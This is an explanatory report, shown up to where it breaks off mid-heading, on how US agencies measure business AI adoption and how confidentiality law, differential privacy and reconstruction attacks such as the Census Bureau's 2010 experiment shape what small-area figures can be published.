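# Balancing confidentiality and usefulness in official data on AI deployment

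## What governments know about AI deployment and what they promise to keep secret

Official data on AI deployment cover which businesses use artificial intelligence, what they use it for, and how their workforces change. In the United States, most of these data come from the Census Bureau, which promises by law not to reveal what any one person or business reported. This makes figures for small places and narrow industries the hardest to publish, because each one is based on only a few businesses.

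Suppose a county has three warehouses, which employ 400, 60 and 40 people, and the largest has just handed its picking and scheduling to AI systems. A table of AI use by county and industry would show that one in three of the county's warehouses uses AI, and anyone who saw the new machines arrive would know which one. The employment table would also reveal how many people that warehouse employs. If total warehouse employment falls from 500 to 420 over the year, the owner of the 60-person warehouse can subtract those 60 and find that the other two employ 360. If that owner knows that the small rival employs between 35 and 45 people, the automated warehouse must employ between 315 and 325. The owner now knows a competitor's headcount to within about 2 percent, and that it shed roughly 80 jobs after automating.

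Each warehouse in the example is an establishment, meaning a single business location, and the company that owns it may run fifty others. Each entry in a published table, such as warehouse employment of 420 in one county, is a cell, and a cell based on few respondents is a small cell. The example's employment table has a real counterpart in County Business Patterns, the Census Bureau's annual counts of establishments, employment and payroll by industry and county. The AI table has no real counterpart. The bureau's most frequent survey of AI use gives no geographic detail finer than states and the 25 largest metropolitan areas, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

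### What the official data cover

That survey is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function. In early May 2026, 19.8 percent did, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The Annual Business Survey is slower and more detailed. It goes to about 300,000 firms in most years and 850,000 in years ending in 2 or 7, and its results often describe a period two years in the past, according to *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025). Its 2019 round asked firms how intensively they used AI, why they had adopted it, and whether it had changed the number and skills of their workers. Only 3.2 percent of firms used AI in 2016–2018. Most of those reported no change in headcount, while about 15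 percent reported an increase and fewer than 10 percent a decrease. The 2023 round also found that new technology had little effect on the number or skills of workers (Census Bureau, 2025), but its data end in 2022 and so barely cover the generative AI tools that spread afterwards.

The Management and Organizational Practices Survey covers about 30,000 manufacturing plants and, unusually, collects its answers plant by plant. In 2021, 23 percent of plants used some form of AI, or 13 percent under a stricter definition. Census Bureau economists have also searched the text of 60 million applications for employer tax numbers, filed between 2004 and 2023, for signs of AI. They found about 22,000 AI-related applications, but could rarely tell from the wording whether a business planned to use AI or sell it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, is working to measure the size of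 the AI industry itself. Its director, Arora (2026), promised experimental figures before the end of the year.

Unlike these sources, the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics records (LEHD) follow individual workers. They join employers' quarterly wage reports to the workers named in them, so researchers can see a person leave one employer, spend time without work and join another. The records include the industry of each job but not the occupation, and they lag by four to six months, according to Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. Beech also points out that BTOS and Annual Business Survey answers remain unconnected to LEHD, although the Census Bureau holds all of them. The obstacle does not seem to be technical. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets*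 (2026) notes that the bureau's surveys can link to long-run employment data, and researchers have already matched Annual Business Survey answers to the Longitudinal Business Database, which tracks establishments over time. The data still do not connect a firm's adoption of AI to what then happens to its workers.

All such linking needs microdata, the records of individual people, firms or establishments before they are added up. A microdata record might show, for example, that a given warehouse has 320 workers and schedules them with AI. The public sees BTOS as tables, while approved researchers can use the microdata at federal research data centres, according to *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* (Boettcher, 2024).

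In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Beech reports that 90 percent of the American firms surveyed had at least one such tool. That is a much looser test than the BTOS question, and the result shows how much a question's wording can affect the answer.

### Who uses the figures, and why they want detail

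The Federal Reserve is one user. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, relied on BTOS for the share of firms that have adopted AI. Professional services had one of the highest adoption rates, but the data did not separate the lawyers, accountants, advertising agencies, engineers and computer services firms within that sector. Brookings' *Counting AI* gives examples of local and regional users. A local workforce board might start retraining when AI use rises in nearby writing and marketing businesses, and a regional planner might use similar figures to anticipate demand for electricity and data centres.

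National averages serve these users badly because AI use varies so much by industry and place. In May 2026 the rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and around 14 percent in retail. *Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses* (Dinlersoz, 2024) found AI use clustering in western states, large metropolitan areas and technology hubs. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that a few "superstar" cities led early adoption among start-ups. A change in employment that starts in a few such places could be large there but too small to notice in a national total.

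From 2004 to 2011 the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers why they had carried out mass layoffs, and employers attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to work moving abroad. Economists later compared industries by how much import competition each faced, and associated imports from China with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The Congressional Research Service uses the contrast to warn against simply asking employers what AI has done to their workforce. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the first covers only mass layoffs that employers themselves blamed on moving work abroad, while the second also includes losses at firms that lost business to imports. Similarly, a warehouse can lose jobs because a competitor in the next county automated, and its owner may never describe that as an effect of AI. Comparing industries and places can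 detect such losses, but it requires detailed tables for both.

### The promise of confidentiality

Section 9 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code, *Information as confidential; exception* (2024), allows Commerce Department and Census Bureau staff to use respondents' information only for the statistical purposes for which it was supplied. They may not publish anything that would let a reader identify the data of a particular establishment or individual, and only sworn officers and employees may examine individual reports. Other government bodies may not demand the copy of a census report that a business keeps in its own files, and courts may not admit that copy as evidence without the business's consent.

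The section protects establishments, so an automated warehouse has its own claim to confidentiality, whoever owns it. But the section sets no minimum number of respondents for a table and doesn't define how close an outsider's estimate must be to count as identification, so agencies must decide both. A former Census Bureau economist who spent nearly 17 years there and is now at the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation, writes that agencies often choose the more cautious option. In early 2022, for example, the bureau proposed rounding wages and more than doubling the population threshold for withholding details in the public records of the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. After users objected, it backed down by December and found less damaging alternatives. Some of the detail withheld "because of the law" is therefore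 withheld because of agencies' judgments about the law, which can change.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) extends the duty across the federal government. According to the National Academies' *Practice 8*, agencies such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics had to rely on strong policy statements before Congress passed the act in 2002, whereas the Census Bureau already had a statute. Under the current U.S. Code text, *Confidential Information Protection*, an agency that collects data for statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality may use them only for those purposes. It may disclose them in identifiable form for another purpose only with the respondent's informed consent and the approval of the agency's head, and only where no other law forbids it. Staff who knowingly break the rule face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000,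 or both. The act also lets an agency contract with outside agents, including researchers, to do statistical work on the data under the same limits and penalties.

Statistics that draw on tax records are also subject to tax law. Title 26 lets the Internal Revenue Service share return information with the Census Bureau for statistical work, but a table built even partly on such records may need a disclosure review by the agency that supplied them as well as the bureau's own, according to the Census Bureau's *Title 26, U.S. Code*. Tax Notes' *IRS Publishes Final Regs on Disclosure of Return Info to Census Bureau* reports that Treasury regulations in force since 2003 cover the tax information that goes into LEHD. A table that joined BTOS answers to LEHD to study AI and jobs would therefore probably have to satisfy both Title 13 and Title 26.

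The promise also matters in practice because BTOS is voluntary. Of the roughly 200,000 businesses the bureau contacts in each round, about 20,000 reply. In CIPSEA, Congress found that declining trust in confidentiality harms the accuracy and completeness of statistics, but it did not quantify the harm, so it is hard to know how many of those 20,000 would drop out if the protection weakened. Employers may be especially cautious about AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that they may play down the jobs AI displaces to avoid opposition from their staff, or because they worry about proposals to tax AI adoption. It also suggests that some exaggerate to look innovative. An owner who suspects that an answer could get out can decline to reply, whereas federal and state laws require nearly all employers to submit the tax filings behind the main US job counts.

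### Why a business is harder to hide than a household

One household is a tiny part of a town's household count, but one business can make up most of a published total. Allen reports that US firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 percent of all firms and account for 56.2 percent of employment, while about 57 percent of firms have fewer than five employees. In many local industries, one large employer accounts for nearly all of the published figure.

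This problem is worse when a figure has few contributors. The Economic Innovation Group gives the example of breweries. If a county has one brewery, the published brewery employment is that brewery's payroll count. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to get the other's. A third or fourth brewery does not solve the problem if one is much larger than the rest, as in the warehouse county.

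Public information can make businesses easier to identify in official statistics than households. A reader of household statistics usually has to work out who a record belongs to, but the names and addresses of a county's warehouses are public, and often so is their rough size. Job advertisements can also indicate which businesses use AI. The National Labor Exchange, a public database of online vacancies that is updated daily, includes postings that name AI tools and skills.

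The same difficulty has already helped rule out one possible source of AI data. A Census Bureau team, working with experts at Carnegie Mellon University, looked into asking companies that sell AI about their business customers, which would have measured AI use without another survey of the users. Dinlersoz and colleagues report that the bureau judged the idea infeasible at the time, partly because of disclosure avoidance, the methods that stop published statistics from revealing a respondent's information. They do not explain the problem, but only 0.5 percent of firms sold AI in 2016–2018, so many table cells would be based on data from only one or two sellers.

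### Three reasons a figure is missing

The first reason is a privacy rule. The Census Bureau's *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy* defines disclosure as a release that reveals information about a respondent or "permits deduction" of it, so the rival warehouse owner's subtraction counts. The Commerce Department's 2026 order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, sorts the methods for preventing disclosure into three groups and bans one of them, noise, at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

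- Coarsening means publishing less detail. The table gives warehouse employment as "250 to 499" instead of 420, or gives a figure only for the whole state.
- Suppression means withholding the cell. The economic census, the bureau's five-yearly count of businesses, prints a "D" where the number would be. If a reader could recover that number by subtracting the other cells from a published total, a second cell has to go as well.
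- Noise infusion means changing the data by random amounts before publication. The bureau might multiply the automated warehouse's 320 workers by 1.04 and add 333 to the county total. Differential privacy is a newer form of noise infusion, with a mathematical limit on how much any one respondent can affect the results.

Privacy rules can keep even the figures for an entire sector out of published data. When Dinlersoz and colleagues charted AI use by sector for the winter of 2023–24, they left out US utilities for confidentiality reasons.

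Small samples are a separate cause. A survey reaches only some businesses, and sampling error is the difference between its estimate and what a complete census would have found under the same conditions. If 20 percent of a state's warehouses use AI but 3 of the 10 that answer do, the sampling error is 10 percentage points. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences across all the samples the agency might have drawn. The relative standard error is the standard error divided by the estimate, so an estimate of 20 percent with a standard error of 5 points has a relative standard error of 25 percent.

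BTOS withholds any estimate whose relative standard error exceeds 50 percent, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). For a simple random sample of n businesses, of which a share p use AI, the relative standard error is the square root of (1 − p)/(np), which equals 50 percent when n = 4(1 − p)/p. Meeting the limit takes 16 respondents if 20 percent of businesses use AI, and 76 if 5 percent do. The actual BTOS thresholds will differ because the calculation allows for survey weights. The rule is therefore most likely to suppress estimates for lagging industries where adoption is just beginning. Even an estimate that just passes is imprecise. With 16 respondents and a 20 percent rate, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 36.5 percent. Small samples also limit household surveys. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving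 Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* argues that the Current Population Survey is too small for robust analysis of AI's effects within subgroups of workers in thinly sampled occupations.

The remaining cause is survey design, which removes detail before anyone calculates a standard error or reviews a table for privacy. The Annual Business Survey collects answers by firm, so a company with fifty warehouses, one of them automated, reports once for all fifty. BTOS counts a business that operates in several states in the national figures but not in any state's figures, and treats businesses that span several metropolitan areas or sectors the same way. Large firms use AI more than most and are also the most likely to cross these boundaries, so the local tables overrepresent businesses that operate in one place. In late 2025, Dinlersoz and colleagues were still exploring how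 to measure AI use at a firm's individual establishments.

All three causes would apply to the warehouse county, so removing the privacy rule alone would not produce a BTOS figure. Even if the bureau invited all three warehouses in the same fortnight, and each had the usual one-in-ten chance of replying, there would be a 73 percent chance that none replied. If the automated warehouse belonged to a national chain, its answer would not count towards any local total. Privacy rules matter most in sources that cover every business, such as County Business Patterns, where small samples are not a problem. In BTOS, outsiders may be unable to tell why the bureau withheld a cell, because it prints "S" whether the reason is high sampling error or protecting a respondent.

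## What the mathematics says about publishing small numbers

The rival warehouse owner worked out a competitor's headcount with one subtraction. With several tables, an outsider can expose every business in a small group, even if the agency publishes no cell with fewer than three businesses. Suppose a county has four logistics businesses, A, B, C and D, whose size, trade and opening date anyone can look up. The agency publishes three counts of AI users.

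| Published cell | Businesses in the cell | Number using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more employees | A, B, C | 2 |
| Warehousing | A, B, D | 1 |
| Opened before 2015 | A, C, D | 2 |

The large businesses and the warehouses both include A and B, so the difference between their counts of AI users must come from C and D: C uses AI and D does not. Two of the businesses that opened before 2015 use AI, and since D does not, they must be A and C. A and C are therefore the two large businesses that use AI, so B does not use it. The three counts rule out all but one of the 16 possible patterns of AI use among the four businesses. If each count might be wrong by one in either direction, 11 patterns would remain and the outsider could not be sure about any of the four.

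In ACM Queue, a computing magazine, Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale reconstructed the residents of an invented census block of seven people from its published table. The table withheld every figure based on one or two people, plus others that would have let readers work out the withheld figures by subtraction. It showed that three residents were male, with a median age of 30 and a mean of 44, which cut the possible combinations of their ages from 317,750 to 30. A program that checked all the published figures together took about two seconds on a 2013 laptop to find the only possible set of residents, including each person's age, sex, race and marital status. When one more figure was withheld, there were still only two possible sets.

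### Why enough accurate answers reveal the data

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets too many sufficiently accurate answers about a confidential dataset can rebuild most of it. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, credits their theorem with motivating differential privacy.

Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, set out the argument for n respondents who each have one secret yes-or-no answer. Here the respondents are businesses, and the secret is whether they use AI. An outsider knows each business's public characteristics and wants to learn which ones use AI. The published figures count the AI users in groups that share certain characteristics, and each count may be wrong by up to a fraction α of n.

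Suppose an outsider has a published count of AI users for every possible group of businesses, and each count is within αn of the true one, where n is the number of businesses. Any guess about which businesses use AI that also comes within αn of every published count must be right about all but at most 4αn businesses. With errors of up to 5 percent of n, the outsider therefore recovers at least 80 percent of the answers. To prove the bound, suppose a guess is wrong about more than 4αn businesses. Then it either misses more than 2αn real AI users or wrongly includes more than 2αn non-users. For the group made up of those businesses, the count under the guess differs from the true count by more than 2αn. Since the true count is within αn of the published one, the count under the guess must be more than αn away from it, so the guess doesn't fit.

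This version needs an impractical number of counts, since even 40 businesses form more than a trillion groups. Dinur and Nissim also proved a version in which the number of counts grows only in proportion to n, the number of businesses, using randomly chosen groups. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the answers if the errors are well below the square root of n. For 10,000 businesses, that means errors well below 100, or 1 percent of the total.

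The theorem applies less directly to official tables because agencies don't publish counts for random groups. But Cohen and colleagues point out that many realistic sets of counts can also be used to rebuild records, such as counts of people who share several characteristics. A single table that puts each business in one cell needs much less noise. The risk grows when tables overlap. The Census Bureau has used overlapping tables to rebuild records from its own 2010 census, as Abowd and Hawes describe in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*.

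Preventing reconstruction is not enough to protect every business. An agency could discard a random half of its records and publish scaled-up results from the rest. Nobody could rebuild the discarded half, but the businesses in the half it kept would have no protection.

### A limit on what any one respondent can change

Dinur and Nissim showed that published figures need some error, and in 2006 Nissim and three other computer scientists worked out how to measure the protection a given amount of error provides. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of their paper, compare two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one respondent. A publication method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible published results,

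Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

M is the agency's whole procedure for turning records into a table, including its random noise, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. Because the definition still holds when D and D′ are swapped, one respondent can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is 1.11 at an ε of 0.1, 2.72 at 1 and about 22,000 at 10. A method without randomness could meet the definition only by producing the same table whatever the data.

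The limit set by differential privacy holds whatever else an outsider knows, including every other business's answer. Suppression gives no such assurance, and *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) reports that an attacker who learns one withheld value can sometimes work out a large share of the others. An agency that uses differential privacy can also publish its code and settings, though not the random numbers, so users can calculate how large the errors are likely to be.

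The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The agency first works out the sensitivity of a statistic, which is the most that one respondent could change it. It then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a sharp-peaked curve centred on zero, with

scale = sensitivity ÷ ε

The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times its scale. The mechanism works because shifting the centre of the noise's probability curve by one sensitivity changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε.

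One business can change a count of AI users by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. Suppose a rival knows every business's answer except one warehouse's, and thinks that warehouse is equally likely to use AI or not. An exact count would reveal whether it does, but after seeing the noisy count, the rival can be at most 73 percent sure at an ε of 1, or 52.5 percent at 0.1.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that does not require respondents to trust the agency. Each business flips its yes-or-no answer with a known probability before sending it, and the agency corrects the total for the expected number of flips. At an ε of 1, about 27 percent of answers would be false. The corrected count for a cell of 1,000 businesses would have a standard deviation of about 30, compared with 1.41 if the agency collected true answers and added the noise itself. The agency would lose a lot of accuracy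 to reassure owners who worry about admitting to AI use.

For the 2020 census, the bureau used a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which measures the distance between two probability distributions with the Rényi divergence. This divergence comes in different orders, α. For any two datasets that differ in one record, the divergence of order α between their distributions of results must be at most ρα for every α above 1, where ρ (rho) is now the budget. Adding noise from a bell curve with variance (sensitivity)² ÷ (2ρ) meets this limit, so a count at a ρ of 0.5 has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Abowd and colleagues adopted this variant because it gave substantially more accurate results.

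A given ρ corresponds to many pairs of ε and δ, where δ measures how far the guarantee may fall short of the pure definition. An acceptable δ is normally smaller than one divided by the number of records, because publishing one complete record at random would satisfy the guarantee with δ equal to that value.

### What the noise does to a small cell

The amount of Laplace noise added to a count depends on ε, not on the size of the count, so it can heavily distort a small count and barely affect a large one. The table gives the noise's standard deviation as a number of businesses and as a percentage of each cell's count.

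| ε for each count | Standard deviation | Cell of 10 | Cell of 100 | Cell of 1,000 | Standard deviation of a change between two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 14% | 1.4% | 0.14% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 141% | 14% | 1.4% | 20 |

The last column matters most for studying AI, because an effect is usually a change, such as more AI users than last year or fewer jobs. Each year's figure has its own noise, so the standard deviation of the noise in the difference is √2 times as large as in a single year's figure. Suppose the number of AI-using warehouses in a cell rises from 10 to 14. At an ε of 1 a year, the rise is twice the standard deviation of the noise. But the two years' figures together have then used a total budget of 2 for any warehouse that appears in both. Keeping the two-year total at 1 doubles the standard deviation to 4.0, as large as the rise. At an ε of 0.1 a year,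 the cell would need about 40 new AI users for the rise to be twice the standard deviation.

Researchers can recover some of the lost information by pooling counties. If 100 counties each gain four AI users, the gains add up to 400, while independent noise adds up to a standard deviation of only 20 at an ε of 1 a year. Pooling therefore lets them measure a change that many counties share, even when they can't see it in any one county, but it doesn't help with an effect confined to a single county. A sample survey such as BTOS would have sampling error on top of the noise.

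A better method of adding noise would not make the smallest cells both confidential and useful. Dwork and colleagues show that a method with a privacy budget of ε for one respondent has a budget of kε for any group of k respondents. At an ε of 0.1, if all three warehouses in the earlier example switched to AI, the probability of any published result would change by a factor of at most e^0.3, or 1.35, so a reader would learn almost nothing about whether the county's warehouses had automated. At an ε of 1, the limit rises to e^3, or about 20, so the table could be informative, but a rival could also learn more from it.

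### Many tables, one budget

Privacy budgets add up across tables that include the same business, so ten tables with an ε of 0.1 each give that business a total ε of 1. An agency that wants to publish twelve monthly counts within a total ε of 1 has to give each count one-twelfth. The noise in each count then has a standard deviation of 17, which is more than the entire count in a cell of 10. The agency would have to split the budget the same way to publish twelve tables that divide businesses by different characteristics.

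Cells that don't overlap can each use the full privacy budget. This applies to a table of AI use by industry, because each business belongs to only one industry. A second table by state counts the same businesses again, so the agency must divide the budget between the two tables. A single table of industry by state would count each business only once, but its cells would be much smaller, so the same amount of noise would cause larger relative errors.

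The zero-concentrated version works better for many tables because, when a fixed ρ is split equally among k tables, the noise in each grows with the square root of k instead of with k. Each of twelve monthly tables would have about 3.5 times as much noise as a single table, instead of 12 times as much. Because ρ and ε measure different guarantees, these figures do not compare the noise needed for the same protection.

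The total should also include what other agencies publish from overlapping records. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, the main US count of jobs by establishment. Its records have 54 owners, including the states and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and each can publish its own tables. Under cell suppression, a federal table and one state's table can together undo the protection of another state's data. Differential privacy gives a way to add up the exposure, but someone still has to track the total across agencies.

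### Why totals are harder than counts

A warehouse with 2,000 workers adds one to a count of warehouses that use AI, as does a warehouse with 20, but it adds 2,000 to a total of jobs. If the largest warehouse an agency needs to protect has 2,000 workers, the sensitivity of the total is 2,000. At an ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2,800 workers. The agency would have to add noise on that scale to every cell, including the one for the county whose three warehouses employ 420 people in total. Tailoring the noise to the largest warehouse in each county would reveal something about that warehouse.

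The agency could cap each business's contribution at 100 workers. This would reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 141, but the capped total is wrong before the agency adds any noise. In the warehouse county, employment at the automated warehouse fell from 400 to 320 while its neighbours stayed at 60 and 40. The capped total is 200 in both years, so it doesn't show the loss of 80 jobs. Seeman, Sexton and Pujol (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, describe this choice between huge noise and huge bias as the central difficulty with such data. One retailer or hospital can account for most of the jobs in a rural area, so a method that hides its employment also hides most of the area's employment.

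Another option is to protect one worker instead of one establishment. The sensitivity is then 1 and the noise is tiny, but the rival could learn the automated warehouse's headcount to within a worker or two. Webb and colleagues argue that this is too weak. They point out that Disneyland Resort, with about 36,000 employees, publishes its headcount only to the nearest thousand, which suggests that large employers want more protection. But hiding Disneyland completely would make the region's statistics meaningless.

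Seeman and colleagues propose letting the privacy loss grow with the size of the business. In one of their examples, a business uses one unit of privacy-loss budget for every 50 employees, rounded up. The automated warehouse with 320 workers would use seven units and its 40-person neighbour one. The agency publishes this rule, but only the business can look up its exposure. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) develops methods in which privacy loss grows more slowly with size. Its tests include simulated County Business Patterns data on employment and payroll for 323,402 establishments.

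The objection is that large businesses get strictly weaker protection, and Title 13 makes no exception for size. A large employer's existence is no secret, so the method from Webb and colleagues instead protects its exact value within a range. They prefer ranges that depend on the square root of the value. If two headcounts were "close" whenever their square roots differed by no more than 1, the 40-person warehouse could plausibly have from 28 to 54 workers, the 320-person one from 285 to 357, and Disneyland from about 35,600 to 36,400. The range gets wider as a business grows, but smaller relative to the business's size. How hard it is to distinguish values within a range still depends on a privacy budget.

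This approach suits headcounts better than answers about AI. A warehouse either uses AI or does not, so its answer cannot be concealed among nearby values as a headcount can, and the agency would still need to protect it. Counts of adopters can be protected with relatively little loss of accuracy, while protecting totals that would show what happened to jobs makes them much less accurate.

### How tidying the results introduces bias

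Laplace noise averages out to zero, so it makes a figure less precise without biasing it. But at an ε of 0.1, a true count of 10 has an 18 percent chance of coming out negative. Agencies rarely want to publish negative counts, but replacing them with zero shrinks only the downward errors, which makes the published figures too high on average.

The average bias for a true count x is half the noise scale times e^(−x ÷ scale). It is therefore at most half the scale and shrinks quickly as the count grows, as *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) shows. At an ε of 0.1 the scale is 10, so the published count for a cell with no AI users averages 5. The average bias is 1.8 for a cell with 10 users and almost zero for a cell with 100.

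Making the cells add up then moves the error to other places. Suppose a state has 90 counties with no AI-using warehouses and 10 counties with 90 each, so the true total is 900. Replacing negative results with zero adds about 450 warehouses that don't exist. If the agency scales every county down to match the true total, the 10 counties with AI-using warehouses fall from 90 to about 60 each, and the others still appear to have a few. Someone studying these figures would conclude that AI use is spread much more evenly than it is.

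The census method makes its adjustments with a more elaborate least-squares procedure, but the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes errors in the same direction, upward for small populations and somewhat downward for larger ones. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) proves that a standard adjustment to make results satisfy linear equations, such as parts adding up to a total, introduces no bias unless the agency also forbids negative numbers. Better adjustments can reduce the worst error, but *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) proves that some bias is unavoidable when every result has to be non-negative.

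These adjustments don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because they use only the noisy results, not the confidential records. An agency could therefore publish the unadjusted figures as well. A count of minus six looks odd in a table, but researchers who average it with other counties' figures will get the right answer. *Harnessing the Known Unknowns*, Gong, Groshen and Vadhan's introduction to a journal issue on the 2020 census, reports Gong's call for the Census Bureau to release such figures.

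### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits how much more an outsider can learn about a respondent when that respondent's record is included in the data, but not what the outsider can learn from everyone else's records. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an outsider knows to be a smoker. A study that links smoking to lung disease lets the outsider conclude that Alice is at risk, whether or not she took part. Similarly, if a survey showed that 95 percent of large warehouses use AI, a rival could correctly guess that a particular large warehouse does, even if its owner never replied.

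A count can reveal information about every member of a small, uniform group. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset showing that all ten people of a certain age, sex and ethnicity in a postcode have cancer. It treats this as a disclosure even though nobody has rebuilt the full dataset. If all ten large warehouses in a county use AI, an exact count reveals that each of them does. With noise at an ε of 1, the count would still fall between 8 and 12 about 86 percent of the time, so readers could infer that most or all of them use AI. The Census Bureau's definition of disclosure covers a release that permits deduction of a respondent's information. Whether that definition covers this kind of inference is a legal question that the mathematics can't settle.

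The guarantee also depends on what counts as one respondent. If an agency protects each establishment with an ε of 1, a company with fifty warehouses has a combined ε of 50, which is no meaningful limit. Competitors might then learn about a national AI programme that no single warehouse's figures would reveal.

The calculation leaves out other risks. The agency still holds the true records, so the noise offers no protection against a staff member who leaks them. If the agency publishes certain totals exactly, as the bureau did with state populations, it leaves those totals out of the privacy accounting. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST issued guidelines to help organisations judge sellers' promises, such as claims that re-identification will be impossible. According to Abowd and colleagues, the method limits the additional risk from including a person's data but does not make that person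 unidentifiable.

### Why epsilon is a value judgement

No formula gives the right ε. Dwork and colleagues call it "a parameter chosen by policy", in contrast to sensitivity, which follows from the statistic itself. Theory rules out only extreme values. If ε is far below one divided by the number of respondents, every possible dataset produces nearly the same results and the table is useless. If ε is 10 or more, the formal limit is so loose that it guarantees little protection. The Census Bureau chose a value above 10 for the 2020 census, and the National Academies observed that it is harder to know how much protection such high values actually provide.

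Between those extremes, the choice depends on how much harm a disclosure would do and how useful the figures are. Abowd and colleagues say policymakers should make that choice. The bureau's policy committee generally set a minimum level of accuracy and looked for the smallest privacy-loss budget that met it. Starting from a maximum acceptable privacy loss would have put the burden on data users instead.

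How to divide the privacy budget is also a judgement. Gong and colleagues point out that, for a fixed total privacy loss, making some statistics more accurate makes others less accurate, so there is no single best solution. For AI data, a local workforce board would want the budget used on counties, while the Federal Reserve might prefer detailed industries. Dwork and colleagues prove that a one-off release cannot answer every possible question accurately unless the database is enormous, because the number of records needed grows exponentially with the detail in each record. A system that answers questions as they arrive can answer any one of them accurately, but each answer uses up some of the budget.

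Critics object to differential privacy itself as well as to particular settings. The National Academies compare it to statistical methods that minimise the worst possible loss, which can sacrifice a lot of accuracy in the most likely situations. They concluded that it might be the best strategy for the census but that "the case for it has not been made". Other researchers called for a moratorium, partly because differential privacy prevents users from calculating an essentially unlimited number of statistics. Jarmin and colleagues reply that any method that protects confidentiality has to prevent that. Most of them worked at the Census Bureau and were defending its decision, but Dinur and Nissim's theorem supports them on this point. The critics have a stronger case on the amount and placement of the noise, because an agency that accepts the theorem still has to decide whether publishing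 a county's AI figures is worth the risk to its three warehouses.

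## Experiments that tried to identify people from census tables

Between 2016 and 2019 the Census Bureau tested whether the reconstruction attack that Dinur and Nissim had proved possible in theory would work on its own published tables from the 2010 census. That census had produced more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, or nearly 500 per person. The bureau had protected them mainly by swapping, which meant exchanging the records of some households with those of similar households nearby before making any tables. Households that stood out from their neighbours were more likely to be chosen.

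The bureau also assumed that combining records into tables made them safer to publish. It released 2010 microdata only as a 10 percent sample, and only for areas of at least 100,000 people, but it published tables for single census blocks, some with only one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested whether the microdata could be reconstructed from the tables.

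### From tables to records

The attack used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Those 34 count people by sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity, mostly block by block, and give single years of age only for larger areas called tracts. The records for some blocks can be worked out without a computer. For example, one block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. The first table shows that this person was white, the second that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and the third that he was not Hispanic. Combining the three tables gives his full record, which no single table contains.

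For larger blocks, the team wrote an equation for each published count. With 38 age groups, two sexes, 63 race categories and two ethnicities, a resident can be any of 9,576 types. If x is the number of residents of each type, a count of three women aged 55 to 59 becomes

sum of x over all types that are female and aged 55 to 59 = 3

Every x must be a non-negative whole number. Commercial optimisation software then looked for values that satisfied all of a block's equations. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of 16 records satisfies them.

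The software can also calculate how far any two solutions for a block could differ. When ages were grouped, 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. Across the country, no more than 20.1 percent of the rebuilt records could differ from the records behind the tables. An attacker can work all this out from published figures and so knows which blocks have only one solution. An earlier run without two of the race tables reached certainty for only 83 million people.

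In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that the tables allow a practically infinite number of reconstructions, so the bureau's matches rest on an arbitrary choice among them. The number is enormous for the whole country because the possible reconstructions of each block multiply with those of every other block, but this doesn't protect people on blocks with only one possible reconstruction.

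Even a unique solution recovers only the records as they were after swapping, so the bureau compared the rebuilt file with people's actual responses. Block, sex, age, race and ethnicity all matched for 91.9 percent of the records when ages were grouped and 46.6 percent when exact ages were used. On blocks with fewer than ten people, where the bureau had concentrated its swapping, 74 percent matched with grouped ages.

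### What the 52 million counts

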